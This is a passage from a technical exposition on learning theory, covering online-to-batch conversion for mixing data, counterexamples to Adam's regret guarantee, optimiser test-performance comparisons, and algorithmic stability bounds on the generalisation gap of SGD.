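They also give an example to show why the learner must move slowly. In each round, a fair coin is tossed afresh with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps its previous result, z = 1 or z = −1. (The probability 0.1 is chosen here for illustration.) The loss is zw, with w between −1 and 1. A learner that always bets on a repeat, w_t = −z_{t−1}, has a regret per round of about −0.9. Like the value for the sorted photographs, this is impossible for excess risk, which is never negative. This learner keeps jumping between −1 and 1, so (11) gives no useful bound for it. For SGD with a step size of 0.001, (11) gives an expected excess risk of at most about 0.06 after a million rounds, using τ = 51 and β(τ) = 0.9^τ. For a million independent tosses, the bound would be 0.001.

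Two papers from 2024 bound the generalisation gap of any training method on mixing data. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, imagine a player who knows D and chooses a probability distribution over models in each round before seeing z_t. A model w has loss f(w; z_t) − F(w) in this game, and the comparator is the model that the training method produced. For independent data, the player's expected loss is zero in every round, so the expected generalisation gap is the player's expected regret divided by n. For mixing data, the player learns each example only after a delay, and the bound has an extra term that shrinks as the delay grows. Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, replace the delay with a requirement that the player's choices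 change slowly. Both bounds use the imaginary player's regret, so low regret for SGD itself over many passes does not help. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot practically check whether an unknown process is mixing, or how fast, unless one already knows something else about it.

The results for mixing data don't make the regret argument work for several passes over a finite training set. After the first pass, every example is one of the n that SGD has already seen, however large τ is. With random twenty-digit numbers, the distribution of these examples has almost no overlap with D, so β(τ) is close to 2. The second term of (11) is then about 2LB, although the excess risk can never be more than LB. If SGD picks examples at random with replacement, the sequence mixes immediately, but to the uniform distribution over the training set, so (11) bounds the training loss.

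### Good test performance without low regret

The implication doesn't hold in reverse either, because a learner can fail on a sequence designed by an opponent and still do well on independent data. The learner that always picks the number with the lowest total loss so far did very badly on alternating losses. On independent tosses of the biased coin, the same learner goes with the majority, and no rule does better on average over the two coins.

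Some problems are easy to learn from independent examples, but no learner has low regret on every sequence of examples. Suppose the models are thresholds between 0 and 1, and a model labels a number positive if it is above the threshold. An opponent can present the midpoint of the interval in which the threshold could still lie and declare the learner's answer wrong. Each label halves the interval but never empties it, so some threshold agrees with all the labels even though the learner has been wrong every time. A learner that guesses at random is still wrong in half of the rounds on average if the opponent chooses the labels by tossing a coin. But if the numbers are independent draws and a fixed threshold determines their labels, any threshold that fits 1,000 examples has an expected error rate of at most about 0.2% on new ones.

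Orabona therefore states the conversion in one direction only: if a low-regret learner exists, it also solves the statistical problem. *Low-Regret Learning* (2012), a notebook page, objects to calling the study of regret "on-line learning", because an online algorithm can aim at low risk instead, as the early uses of stochastic optimisation for regression implicitly did.

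## Do optimisers with better regret guarantees give better test results?

Engineers train most large neural networks with variants of SGD that choose a separate step size for each parameter. Some of these optimisers have a regret guarantee for convex losses and others provably lack one, but in the cases below the guarantee doesn't go along with good test results.

### A separate step size for each parameter

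Duchi, Hazan and Singer published AdaGrad in 2011. Write g_{t,j} for the gradient with respect to parameter j at step t. AdaGrad's update is

w_{t+1,j} = w_{t,j} − η g_{t,j} / √(g_{1,j}² + … + g_{t,j}²).

For example, suppose a text classifier has one parameter per word, η is 0.1 and every non-zero gradient has size 1. After 10,000 examples, the parameter of a word that occurred in all of them moves by 0.001 per step, while the parameter of a word appearing for the first time moves by 0.1.

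AdaGrad's regret bound for convex losses is proportional to the sum of these square roots over all parameters. The common word adds 100 to the sum, and a word that occurred four times adds 2. Reddi, Kale and Kumar note in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first presented at a 2018 conference) that this bound can be considerably better than SGD's when most gradients are zero or small. When they are not, the step sizes shrink quickly and AdaGrad often does badly on neural networks.

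Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in 2015, replaces the sum with a moving average that gradually forgets old gradients. For each parameter it computes

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t,
v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²,
w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t m_t / (√v_t + ε).

The decay parameters β₁ and β₂ control how quickly past gradients fade from the averages, and the usual recommended values are 0.9 and 0.999. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient is steady, m_t/√v_t is close to 1 or −1 whether the gradient is 1,000 or 0.001, so the step is about η_t either way. Kingma and Ba also gave a proof that Adam's average regret goes to zero on convex problems if η_t shrinks like 1/√t.

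### How Adam's bound fell

The proof was wrong. The argument for (4) used a fixed step size, which made the distances to the comparator u cancel. If the step size changes, each step leaves behind a term

½ (1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1}) · (w_t − u)².   (12)

If step sizes never grow, these terms are never negative, so we can replace every squared distance with its largest possible value, and the sum reduces to a single term. AdaGrad's step sizes never grow, because its sum of squares only increases. Adam's effective step size, η_t/√v_t, grows whenever a large gradient's contribution to v_t decays faster than η_t shrinks. Reddi and colleagues showed that the original proof for Adam did not account for this.

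They also showed that the theorem itself is false, using an example with one parameter w between −1 and 1. The loss is Cw in every third round, with C > 2, and −w in the others, so the best fixed choice is −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam stays near 1, and its regret grows by at least 2C − 4 every three rounds. This β₂ is unrealistically small, but making the large slope rarer and larger extends the result to all settings with β₁ < √β₂. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, where the slope was 1,010 once every 101 rounds and −10 otherwise, Adam again went to 1, the worst point in the range.

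AMSGrad, a repair to Adam, divides the update by the square root of the largest v_t so far, so the effective step size cannot grow. Its regret bound is roughly of order √T. It also had lower training and test loss than Adam on a small image classifier, but Adam is still more popular.

This left open the settings with β₁ ≥ √β₂, and the counterexamples needed ever larger slopes as the decay parameters approached 1. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) construct, for every fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1, a problem with slopes no larger than 3 on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero.

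### Heilman and Mohanty's example

The parameter w again lies between −1 and 1, and the slopes of the loss repeat in the order 2 + δ, −1, −1. These three slopes add up to δ, so a fixed w has a total loss of δw every three rounds, and the best choice is w = −1.

The simplest case has no memory (β₁ = β₂ = 0), so Adam's step depends only on the sign of the gradient. With δ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, Adam moves left by 0.01 once and right by 0.01 twice in every cycle, so starting from 0 it reaches 1 after about 300 rounds. Gradient descent with the same step size moves left by 0.03 and right by 0.02 in every cycle, and reaches −1 in the same time. The loss per cycle is about 1 at w = 1, compared with −1 at the best choice, w = −1. Adam's regret is therefore about 2 per cycle, or 0.67 per round, which is 2δ/3.

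With memory and a large slope of exactly 2, the average m_t settles into a cycle of three values that add up to zero: A + B, −A and −B, with A and B positive. Adam divides each by √v_t, and v_t is largest just after the large gradient. The one push to the left is divided by a larger number than the two pushes to the right, so the net movement is to the right. Raising the large slope to 2 + δ, for a small enough positive δ, doesn't change this direction but makes −1 the best choice. Adam still drifts to 1, so its average regret tends to 2δ/3.

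With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the settings used to train GPT-3, the drift goes the wrong way only if δ is below about 0.0027. The average regret is then at most 0.0018 per round, although the loss in a single round can be 2. With β₂ = 0.999, δ must be below about 0.00005 for this to happen. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for Adam, but in this example the regret at practical settings is small.

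The same slopes defeat two popular successors of Adam:

- AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which is called weight decay. Between −1 and 1 this would work against the drift, so Heilman and Mohanty move the problem to the interval from −4 to −2, where the shrinkage also pushes to the right. AdamW ends at −2, although −4 is best.
- Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and makes its update about equally strong in every direction. For a single parameter it simply uses the sign of m_t, so it too moves left once and right twice.

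AdaGrad and AMSGrad escape because their divisors barely change within a cycle once training has gone on long enough.

Adam still ends at 1 if the slopes are drawn independently instead of arriving in a fixed order, with each slope equal to 2 + δ with probability 1/3 and −1 otherwise. The population risk is then F(w) = δw/3, so Adam's excess risk is 2δ/3. On this problem, Adam has poor regret and also performs poorly on new data.

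### The same methods train most large models

BERT and GPT-3 were trained with Adam, and Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 with AdamW. Heilman and Mohanty point out that the 2018 counterexample already applied to the settings used for all four. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) call adaptive methods the de facto standard and mention several recent reports of large-scale training with variants of Muon.

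This does not contradict the theorems. In them, the losses are chosen after β₁ and β₂ are fixed, whereas engineers choose the settings for the problem they have. Heilman and Mohanty cite work showing that, for a fixed problem, Adam converges with some settings. A network's loss is also not convex, so the regret bounds of SGD, AdaGrad and AMSGrad don't cover it either.

Zhang and colleagues compare Adam with momentum SGD, which also averages past gradients but doesn't rescale them. They focus on training loss, but some of their runs make only one pass over the data, and in those runs, by (6), the loss on each batch before the update estimates the loss on new data. A language model with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens in batches of 1,024, ended with a loss of 3.68 with Adam and 4.00 with SGD. For an image model, SGD's final loss was about 12% lower than Adam's. Larger batches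 favoured Adam in all their settings. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on the data and the architecture, even though SGD's convex guarantee was the same throughout.

### A valid regret bound and 49% test error

An optimiser with a valid regret bound can still give poor test results. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a convex problem on which AdaGrad, which has such a bound, does little better than guessing on new data.

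The model is linear, the loss is squared error, and labels are 1 or −1, with 1 slightly more common. The first feature of every example is its label, so a model that uses only this feature is always right. Two more features are always 1. Each example also has features of its own that no other example shares: one if its label is 1 and five if its label is −1. With 51 positive and 49 negative training examples, both methods fit the training set perfectly, but with different weights:

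| Feature | Value if label is 1 | Value if label is −1 | AdaGrad's weight | Gradient descent's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Two constant features | 1 each | 1 each | 0.25 each | 0.01 each |
| Features of one example | 1 (one feature) | 1 (five features) | ±0.25 | ±0.01 |

On a new example, only the first three weights matter. AdaGrad outputs 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one, so it labels everything positive. If 51% of new examples are positive, its error rate is 49%. Gradient descent outputs 0.99 and −0.95, so it makes no mistakes. SGD converges to the same weights as gradient descent, and Adam converges to the same weights as AdaGrad.

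The two methods differ from the first step. When the weights start at zero, the gradient on the whole training set has size 100 for the label feature, 2 for each constant feature and 1 for each individual feature. Gradient descent moves the weights in those proportions. AdaGrad divides each component of the gradient by its own size, so all the weights move equally far, and on this problem they stay equal in size throughout training.

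AdaGrad would have done well in a single pass over fresh examples. When an individual feature appears, its weight is still zero, as it is in the best model w⋆, so it adds nothing to the regret against w⋆. Only the three shared features contribute, and if their weights stay bounded, this regret grows like √n. Online-to-batch conversion then gives the averaged model a small excess risk. Wilson and colleagues instead analyse training that uses the whole training set at every step. Once examples repeat, low regret guarantees only low training loss.

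### Neural networks in 2017, and the replies

Wilson and colleagues also trained four neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SGD's best test error was 7.65%. The best adaptive method, RMSProp, which is essentially Adam with β₁ = 0, reached 9.60%. SGD also gave the lowest test loss for a language model trained on *War and Peace*, though RMSProp was close behind. On one parsing task, Adam was among the best on the training data and the worst on held-out sentences. Wilson and colleagues concluded that practitioners should reconsider using adaptive methods.

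Many replies concerned tuning. Wilson and colleagues had tuned the step size and its decay, but left ε at its default. If ε is much larger than √v_t, Adam divides every parameter's step by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum. With a thorough enough search, Adam should therefore never do worse than SGD with momentum. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) found this in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, and suggest that the range of settings searched may be the most important factor in published rankings. According to *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), SGD's advantage disappeared in two replications of the CIFAR-10 experiment that also tuned ε.

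Another reply was that the problem lay in how weight decay is usually applied. The traditional method adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, but Adam then rescales the penalty's gradient along with everything else, so parameters with large gradients shrink less. Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW instead shrinks the weights directly. This doesn't settle the matter, because *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) cites an earlier result in which Adam, using the whole training set at each step, had a high test error even with weight decay.

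Balles and Hennig (2018), in *Dissecting Adam*, split Adam's update into the sign of m_t and a factor that shortens the step when gradients are noisy, and traced the problem to the sign. Wilson's construction also makes a method that uses only signs fail, but it doesn't apply to one that keeps the noise factor and drops the sign. They then trained a network on the CIFAR-100 image set. Adam had a much lower training loss than SGD with momentum but did worse on the test set, and the sign-only method behaved almost identically to Adam. The method without signs did better than SGD. That pattern appeared on only one of their four problems, and they chose step sizes by test accuracy.

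Small changes to the original construction can also reverse its result. In *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems*, Shah, Kyrillidis and Sanghavi (2019) made the label feature smaller and used a variant of AdaGrad with a more extreme rescaling. With ten training examples and a label feature of ±1/32, the variant was right on 100% of new examples, while gradient descent was right on 63%.

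### Test results in 2026

Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning*, compared 15 optimisers on 17 tabular datasets, giving each the same tuning budget and scoring them on separate test sets. Muon performed best overall. Across five types of network, it beat AdamW in 55 comparisons, tied in 25 and lost in 5, though the average improvement was only about 0.3%. SGD with momentum was not among the three methods that consistently beat AdamW on the basic network.

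Muon's lead over AdamW depends on whether the two are given equal data or equal training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained small language and image models, and Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired runs with the same amount of data. But Muon's steps take longer, and with equal training time AdamW had the lower validation loss on language. For models that generate data by gradually removing noise, *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that no optimiser was best in every case, and that a lower loss did not always come with better samples.

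Muon and AdamW both lack a general regret guarantee, so regret guarantees can't explain why one beats the other. SGD has one, but it has done better than adaptive methods in some comparisons and worse in others. In these cases, a regret guarantee doesn't predict which optimiser will give better test results.

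## How does stability limit the gap between training and test loss?

Once SGD reuses examples, low regret limits only the training loss. To bound the population risk, we also need to bound the generalisation gap, and algorithmic stability lets us do this for any number of passes. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss of the model it produces.

### Uniform stability

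Write A(S) for the model that algorithm A produces from the training set S. The algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter γ if

|f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)| ≤ γ   (13)

for every example z and every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. The notion comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, who remove an example instead of replacing it. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so it changes the loss by at most twice as much.

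SGD makes random choices, so Hardt and colleagues compare losses averaged over those choices. They still take the worst case over training sets and the example z, so γ does not depend on the distribution D.

Stability limits the generalisation gap only, so a bound on excess risk also needs a small optimisation error.

### The replace-one proof

Uniform stability implies that the expected generalisation gap is at most γ. To prove this, draw the training set S and one more example z′ from D, all independently. Let S^(i) be the training set S with z_i replaced by z′. Because A never saw z′,

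E[F(A(S))] = E[f(A(S); z′)].   (14)

The training loss is an average of terms f(A(S); z_i), in which the model has seen the example. But z_i and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging their names changes no expected value:

E[f(A(S); z_i)] = E[f(A(S^(i)); z′)].   (15)

Averaging (15) over i and subtracting it from (14) gives

E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) · Σ_i E[f(A(S); z′) − f(A(S^(i)); z′)].   (16)

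Each term on the right compares two models on the same example, and their training sets differ in one training example. By (13), each term is at most γ in absolute value, so their average is too.

For the lookup table from earlier, every term in (16) is 0.5, because the table is always right on z′ if z′ was in the training set and wrong half the time otherwise. The gap between its training error and its error on new numbers is also 0.5.

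The proof needs independent examples, because otherwise exchanging z_i and z′ in (15) could change the expected value. A may go through S many times or solve for the exact minimiser, as long as γ stays small, whereas in the online-to-batch argument the learner had to compute w_t before seeing z_t.

### The sample mean

Suppose each example z is a point in the unit ball, the model w is also a point, and the loss is half the squared distance between them, f(w; z) = ½‖w − z‖². The empirical risk minimiser is the average of the n training points. Replacing z_i with z′ moves the average by ‖z′ − z_i‖/n, which is at most 2/n because two points in the unit ball are at most 2 apart.

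The gradient of the loss is w − z, so its length is also at most 2 and the loss is 2-Lipschitz on the ball. Moving the model by 2/n therefore changes the loss on any example by at most 4/n. With 1,000 points, the expected generalisation gap is at most 0.004, regardless of the ball's dimension.

The exact gap in this case is σ²/n, where σ² is the expected squared distance of a point from the population mean. Since σ² is at most 1, the gap is at most 0.001, so the stability bound has the right rate but is at least four times too large.

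The stability guarantee also depends on the training points being independent. Suppose all 1,000 training points are copies of a single draw from a mean-zero distribution on the surface of the ball. The algorithm is as stable as before, but its average is that one point, so its training loss is 0 and its expected population risk is 1.

### Adding a penalty

Many empirical risk minimisers are not stable. For the coin with loss −zw, the minimiser on the interval from −1 to 1 is 1 if most tosses are 1, and −1 if most are −1. If the tosses are evenly split, replacing one of them can move the model from 1 to −1 and change the loss by 2, however large n is.

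Regularised empirical risk minimisation adds a penalty on large parameters. It minimises

G_S(w) = F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

over a closed convex set W whose points are all within R of the origin. Assume that f is convex and L-Lipschitz. The penalty makes G_S curve upwards everywhere, so any model w has a value of G_S at least (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖² above that of the minimiser ŵ.

Let ŵ′ be the minimiser for S′, which differs from S in one example. Applying the inequality to both training sets and adding the results gives

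λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖² ≤ [G_S(ŵ′) − G_S(ŵ)] + [G_{S′}(ŵ) − G_{S′}(ŵ′)] ≤ (2L/n)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖.   (17)

The last step holds because the penalties and the n − 1 shared examples cancel. What remains is the difference between the losses of ŵ and ŵ′ on two examples, each divided by n. Dividing (17) by λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ shows that the model moves by at most 2L/(λn), so

γ ≤ 2L²/(λn).   (18)

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved this kind of bound for support vector machines and regularised least squares, two standard methods for classification and regression.

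A larger λ makes the algorithm more stable but pulls the model further from the minimiser of the training loss. To balance the two, compare ŵ with the best model w⋆. Since ŵ minimises G_S, its training loss is at most F_S(w⋆) + λR²/2, and F_S(w⋆) has expected value F(w⋆). Adding the stability bound gives

E[F(ŵ)] − F(w⋆) ≤ λR²/2 + 2L²/(λn).   (19)

The two terms are equal when λ = 2L/(R√n), and the bound is then 2RL/√n. This is twice the bound for one-pass SGD and has the same optimal rate. With R = L = 1 and n = 10,000, λ is 0.02, γ is at most 0.01 and the expected excess risk is at most 0.02.

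For the coin, the regularised model is the average toss divided by λ, cut off at −1 and 1. Replacing one toss moves it by at most 0.01 instead of 2. On the coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time, its expected excess risk is about 0.005, compared with 0.003 for the majority rule, so the penalty does slightly worse here. It helps on harder problems, such as the one constructed in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026), where the only exact minimiser of the training loss does badly on new data.

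### Weaker kinds of stability

Condition (13) is strict, because a single training set can violate it. For a deterministic classifier whose loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, γ can only be 0 or 1, and is 0 only if the loss never depends on the training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore replace this loss with one that falls gradually as the classifier's output moves towards the correct side.

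Another option is to average over training sets. The right-hand side of (16) is an average effect of replacing one example, and bounds on such averages are called on-average stability. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the majority rule has a uniform stability of 2, but the average in (16) is only about 0.008, because nearly even splits are rare. However, the average depends on D, and even when it is small, the gap can still be large on some training sets.

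Hypothesis stability, one of Bousquet and Elisseeff's weaker notions, is the average size of the change in loss when one training example is removed, taken over training sets and new examples. It suits the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a new point by a vote among the k closest training examples. Removing one of the n training examples can change that vote only if that example is among the k closest, which has probability k/n.

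For k = 9 and n = 10,000, a sharper calculation gives a hypothesis stability of about 0.0005. So with 95% confidence, the error rate on new points is at most 0.17 above the leave-one-out error, which is the error rate when each training example is classified using only the others. At 99% confidence, this margin is 0.39. The margin grows like 1/√δ, whereas uniform stability gives margins that grow only with log(1/δ).

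We can also measure stability by how far the parameters move, ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖, instead of by the change in loss. This is convenient for SGD because we can follow the distance between two runs from step to step. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, multiplying this distance by L gives γ. But two neural networks with very different parameters can compute the same function, so the distance can be large even when the loss is the same.

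Averaging parameter stability can remove the need for a Lipschitz condition when the loss f is non-negative and β-smooth. The gradient of such a loss has length at most √(2βf), so it is small wherever the loss is small, as with w². *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses averaged parameter stability to drop the Lipschitz condition for networks whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights.

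Data-dependent stability uses quantities that depend on the actual data distribution instead of the worst case over all distributions. This can give much smaller bounds on easy problems, but evaluating them requires knowing or estimating those quantities. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018) bounded SGD's gap this way for convex and non-convex losses. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) point out in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* that these bounds hold only in expectation.

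The sensitivity can differ between positions in the training sequence, for instance because SGD takes larger steps on some examples. Suppose 100 of 10,000 positions have a sensitivity of 0.01 and the others 0.0001. The worst-case γ is 0.01, but the root mean square is about 0.001. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) proves high-probability bounds that use the root mean square.

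### Bounds that hold with high probability

Feldman and Vondrák give a practical reason to bound the gap with high probability and not only in expectation. Engineers often train many models and keep the one with the lowest training loss, which may be low partly by luck. A bound on the average gap does not apply to the chosen model. If a bound fails with probability δ = 0.0005 for each model, it holds for all of 100 models with 95% confidence. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises ln(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 7.6.

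Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M. Replacing one example changes the population risk of the model by at most γ and its training loss by at most γ + M/n. The gap therefore changes by at most 2γ + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent variables strays from its mean when no single variable matters much, then gives the bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff, here for replacement instead of removal. With probability at least 1 − δ,

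F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S)) ≤ γ + (2nγ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).   (20)

With n = 10,000, the sample mean has γ = 0.0004 and M = 2, and the bound at 95% confidence is 0.12. The regularised minimiser has γ = 0.01 and M = 1, and its bound is 2.47, which is vacuous. More data would not help the regularised minimiser, because its γ shrinks like 1/√n, so the γ√n term in the bound stays constant. The bound is useful only when γ is near 1/n.

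In *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) explain why the earlier argument gives a bound that is too large by a factor of √n. The gap is roughly an average of n terms, one for each training example. The other n − 1 examples can make each term fluctuate by about γ√n, and the earlier argument allows for all n terms fluctuating together. But the covariance of any two terms is at most 4γ², so averaging cancels most of the fluctuation and leaves about γ, plus about M/√n from the random choice of sample.

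This reasoning bounds the typical size of the gap but not its rare large values, which took longer to control. Feldman and Vondrak first improved the bound on these values in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018), and their 2019 paper made it nearly linear in γ. The 2019 proof repeatedly moves to smaller datasets, which introduces a factor of log n. Bousquet and colleagues group the examples into pairs, fours, eights and so on, and add up a similar contribution from each of the log₂ n levels. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removes the logarithm by avoiding these levels.

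All five bounds contain a term of order M√(log(1/δ)/n) for the luck of the sample. They differ in the term for stability, shown here without constants:

| Bound | Stability term | Order when γ = 1/√n and δ is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(Mγ log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ log n · log(n/δ) | (log n)²/√n |
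| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ log n · log(1/δ) | (log n)/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ log(1/δ) | 1/√n |

The constants still matter at ordinary sample sizes. With Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's constants, the newest bound at 95% confidence is 0.24 for the sample mean, twice the old bound. For the regularised minimiser with 10,000 examples, it is 2.76, which is also vacuous. With a million examples and γ = 0.001, it is 0.28, while (20) still gives 2.45.

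A proof that uses only γ, M and n cannot improve the newest bound by more than a constant factor. Liu and Lu showed in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) that gaps of order γ + M/√n can occur with constant probability. Dewasurendra constructed a stable algorithm in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026) whose gap matches the new bound at all the usual confidence levels. The algorithm is artificial, and its number of features is typically exponential in n. A better guarantee for SGD would have to use some other property of SGD.

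For a randomised algorithm, these theorems apply to the loss averaged over the algorithm's random choices. Feldman and Vondrák extend them to individual runs of SGD, with a bound that is larger by at most a logarithmic factor. They also prove that regularised minimisation has an excess risk of order log(n/δ)/√n with high probability, confirming a conjecture that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues made in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010).

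### Learning when some models' training losses mislead

The older approach to guarantees shows that training loss and population risk are close for every model in the class at once, regardless of which algorithm chooses the model. This property is called uniform convergence. If it holds, any model with low training loss also has low population risk. For classification, uniform convergence is also necessary for a class to be learnable, meaning that some algorithm's expected excess risk goes to zero at a rate that holds for every distribution.

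Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this equivalence fails for more general losses. In one of their problems, an online algorithm with online-to-batch conversion learns but empirical risk minimisation does not. In another, empirical risk minimisation succeeds although training loss does not converge uniformly to population risk, even among models very close to the best one.

Vapnik had already noticed a simpler kind of exception. Uniform convergence fails for the class of all lookup tables, with a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, because for any 1,000 training numbers some table is right on all of them and wrong on every other number. If we add one model whose loss is −1 on every example, minimising the training loss always selects that model and gives no excess risk, although uniform convergence still fails. Vapnik set such cases aside as trivial, but the examples of Shalev-Shwartz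 and colleagues do not depend on a single dominant model.

Their main theorem characterises learnability by stability instead of uniform convergence. A problem is learnable exactly when some algorithm is stable, in a suitable averaged sense, and its optimisation error goes to zero as n grows. Regularised minimisation meets both conditions for convex, Lipschitz losses on a bounded set. With λ = 2L/(R√n), its stability parameter and optimisation error are each at most RL/√n.

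The theorem guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists for every learnable problem, but that algorithm may not be possible to run. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a single randomised rule that learns every learnable problem, but they call it highly impractical.

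## How does the number of training passes enter the bound for SGD?

For a smooth, convex loss, each pass adds at most 2L²η to SGD's stability parameter γ, and so to the bound on its generalisation gap. Hardt and colleagues proved this by running SGD on two training sets that differ in one example and tracking the distance between the two models. The method also covers strongly convex losses, where the bound stops growing, and non-convex losses, where the step size has to shrink quickly.

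### Two runs side by side

Let S and S′ be training sets that differ in only one position. We run SGD on both from the same starting point and with the same random choices, so step t uses the same position in both runs. Let Δ_t = ‖w_t − w′_t‖ be the distance between the two models. Δ_t is zero until SGD reaches the position where the sets differ.

Consider a step on an example that both sets share. Let g and g′ be the gradients of its loss at w_t and w′_t. After the step, the squared distance is

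‖(w_t − ηg) − (w′_t − ηg′)‖² = Δ_t² − 2η⟨g − g′, w_t − w′_t⟩ + η²‖g − g′‖².   (21)

If the loss is convex and β-smooth, the inner product of g − g′ with the difference between the two models is at least ‖g − g′‖²/β (co-coercivity). The squared distance after the step is therefore at most Δ_t² − η(2/β − η)‖g − g′‖², which is no larger than Δ_t² as long as η ≤ 2/β. For example, with the loss (β/2)w², a step multiplies w by 1 − ηβ, so it multiplies the distance between two models by |1 − ηβ|, which is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ 2/β.

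On the differing example, the two gradients can point in opposite directions. Each model moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL. If SGD picks examples at random, this happens with probability 1/n at each step, so

E[Δ_{t+1}] ≤ E[Δ_t] + 2η_t L/n.   (22)

Adding up all T steps bounds the expected distance, and multiplying by L turns it into a bound on the difference in loss:

γ ≤ (2L²/n) · (η_1 + … + η_T).   (23)

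One factor of L in (23) limits the size of the updates, and the other converts distance into loss. With a fixed step size, T = kn gives

γ ≤ 2L²ηk.   (24)

For η = 0.01 and L = 1, each pass adds 0.02 to the bound. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound becomes vacuous at 50 passes. The bound is the same with shuffled passes, because SGD uses the example that differs between the two datasets exactly once per pass.

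The number of examples no longer appears in (24). With more data, SGD is less likely to pick the differing example at any one step, but a pass takes proportionally more steps. Ten passes over a million examples therefore have the same bound as ten passes over a thousand, unless the step size shrinks as n grows.

The coin with loss −zw shows that the generalisation gap can grow with the number of passes. Here w can be any real number, not only one between −1 and 1. The gradient is −z for every w, so steps on shared tosses don't change the distance between the two runs. Replacing one head with a tail moves the models a further 2η apart in each pass, which is the most that (24) allows. If the coin is fair and SGD makes k shuffled passes starting from 0, the expected generalisation gap is exactly ηk. With η = 0.01, the expected gap after ten passes is 0.1, which is half the bound.

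Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, prove a general version. They construct a smooth, convex, Lipschitz loss and two training sets for which γ is at least (L/2n) times the sum of the step sizes. Like the coin's loss, theirs has a constant slope in the direction that separates the two runs, so the updates don't bring the models back together. They note that practitioners do not commonly see test performance worsen with longer training, which suggests that many real problems have some property that the worst case lacks.

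### Strong convexity

One such property is strong convexity. A loss f is μ-strongly convex if

f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ + (μ/2)‖u − v‖²

for all u and v, so that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. (Hardt and colleagues write γ for this constant, but here γ is the stability parameter.) With a fixed step size η ≤ 1/β, a step on a shared example now shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ημ, and (22) becomes

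E[Δ_{t+1}] ≤ (1 − ημ) · E[Δ_t] + 2ηL/n.   (25)

The distance stops growing when the amount that a step removes, ημΔ, equals the amount it adds, 2ηL/n. This happens at Δ = 2L/(μn), so for any number of steps

γ ≤ 2L²/(μn).   (26)

With L = 1, μ = 0.02 and n = 10,000, γ is at most 0.01 whether SGD makes one pass or a thousand. The bound on γ has the same form as bound (18), which applies to the exact minimiser of the training loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². The penalty makes the loss λ-strongly convex, but L must then also bound the penalty's slope. That slope grows without limit as ‖w‖ grows, so Hardt and colleagues use projection to keep the parameters inside a ball.

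The sample mean is an example with μ = 1. Each step on a shared point shrinks the distance between the two runs by a factor of 1 − η, and each step on the differing point adds at most 2η. The expected distance therefore levels off at no more than 2/n, which is also the most that the exact average can move when one data point is replaced.

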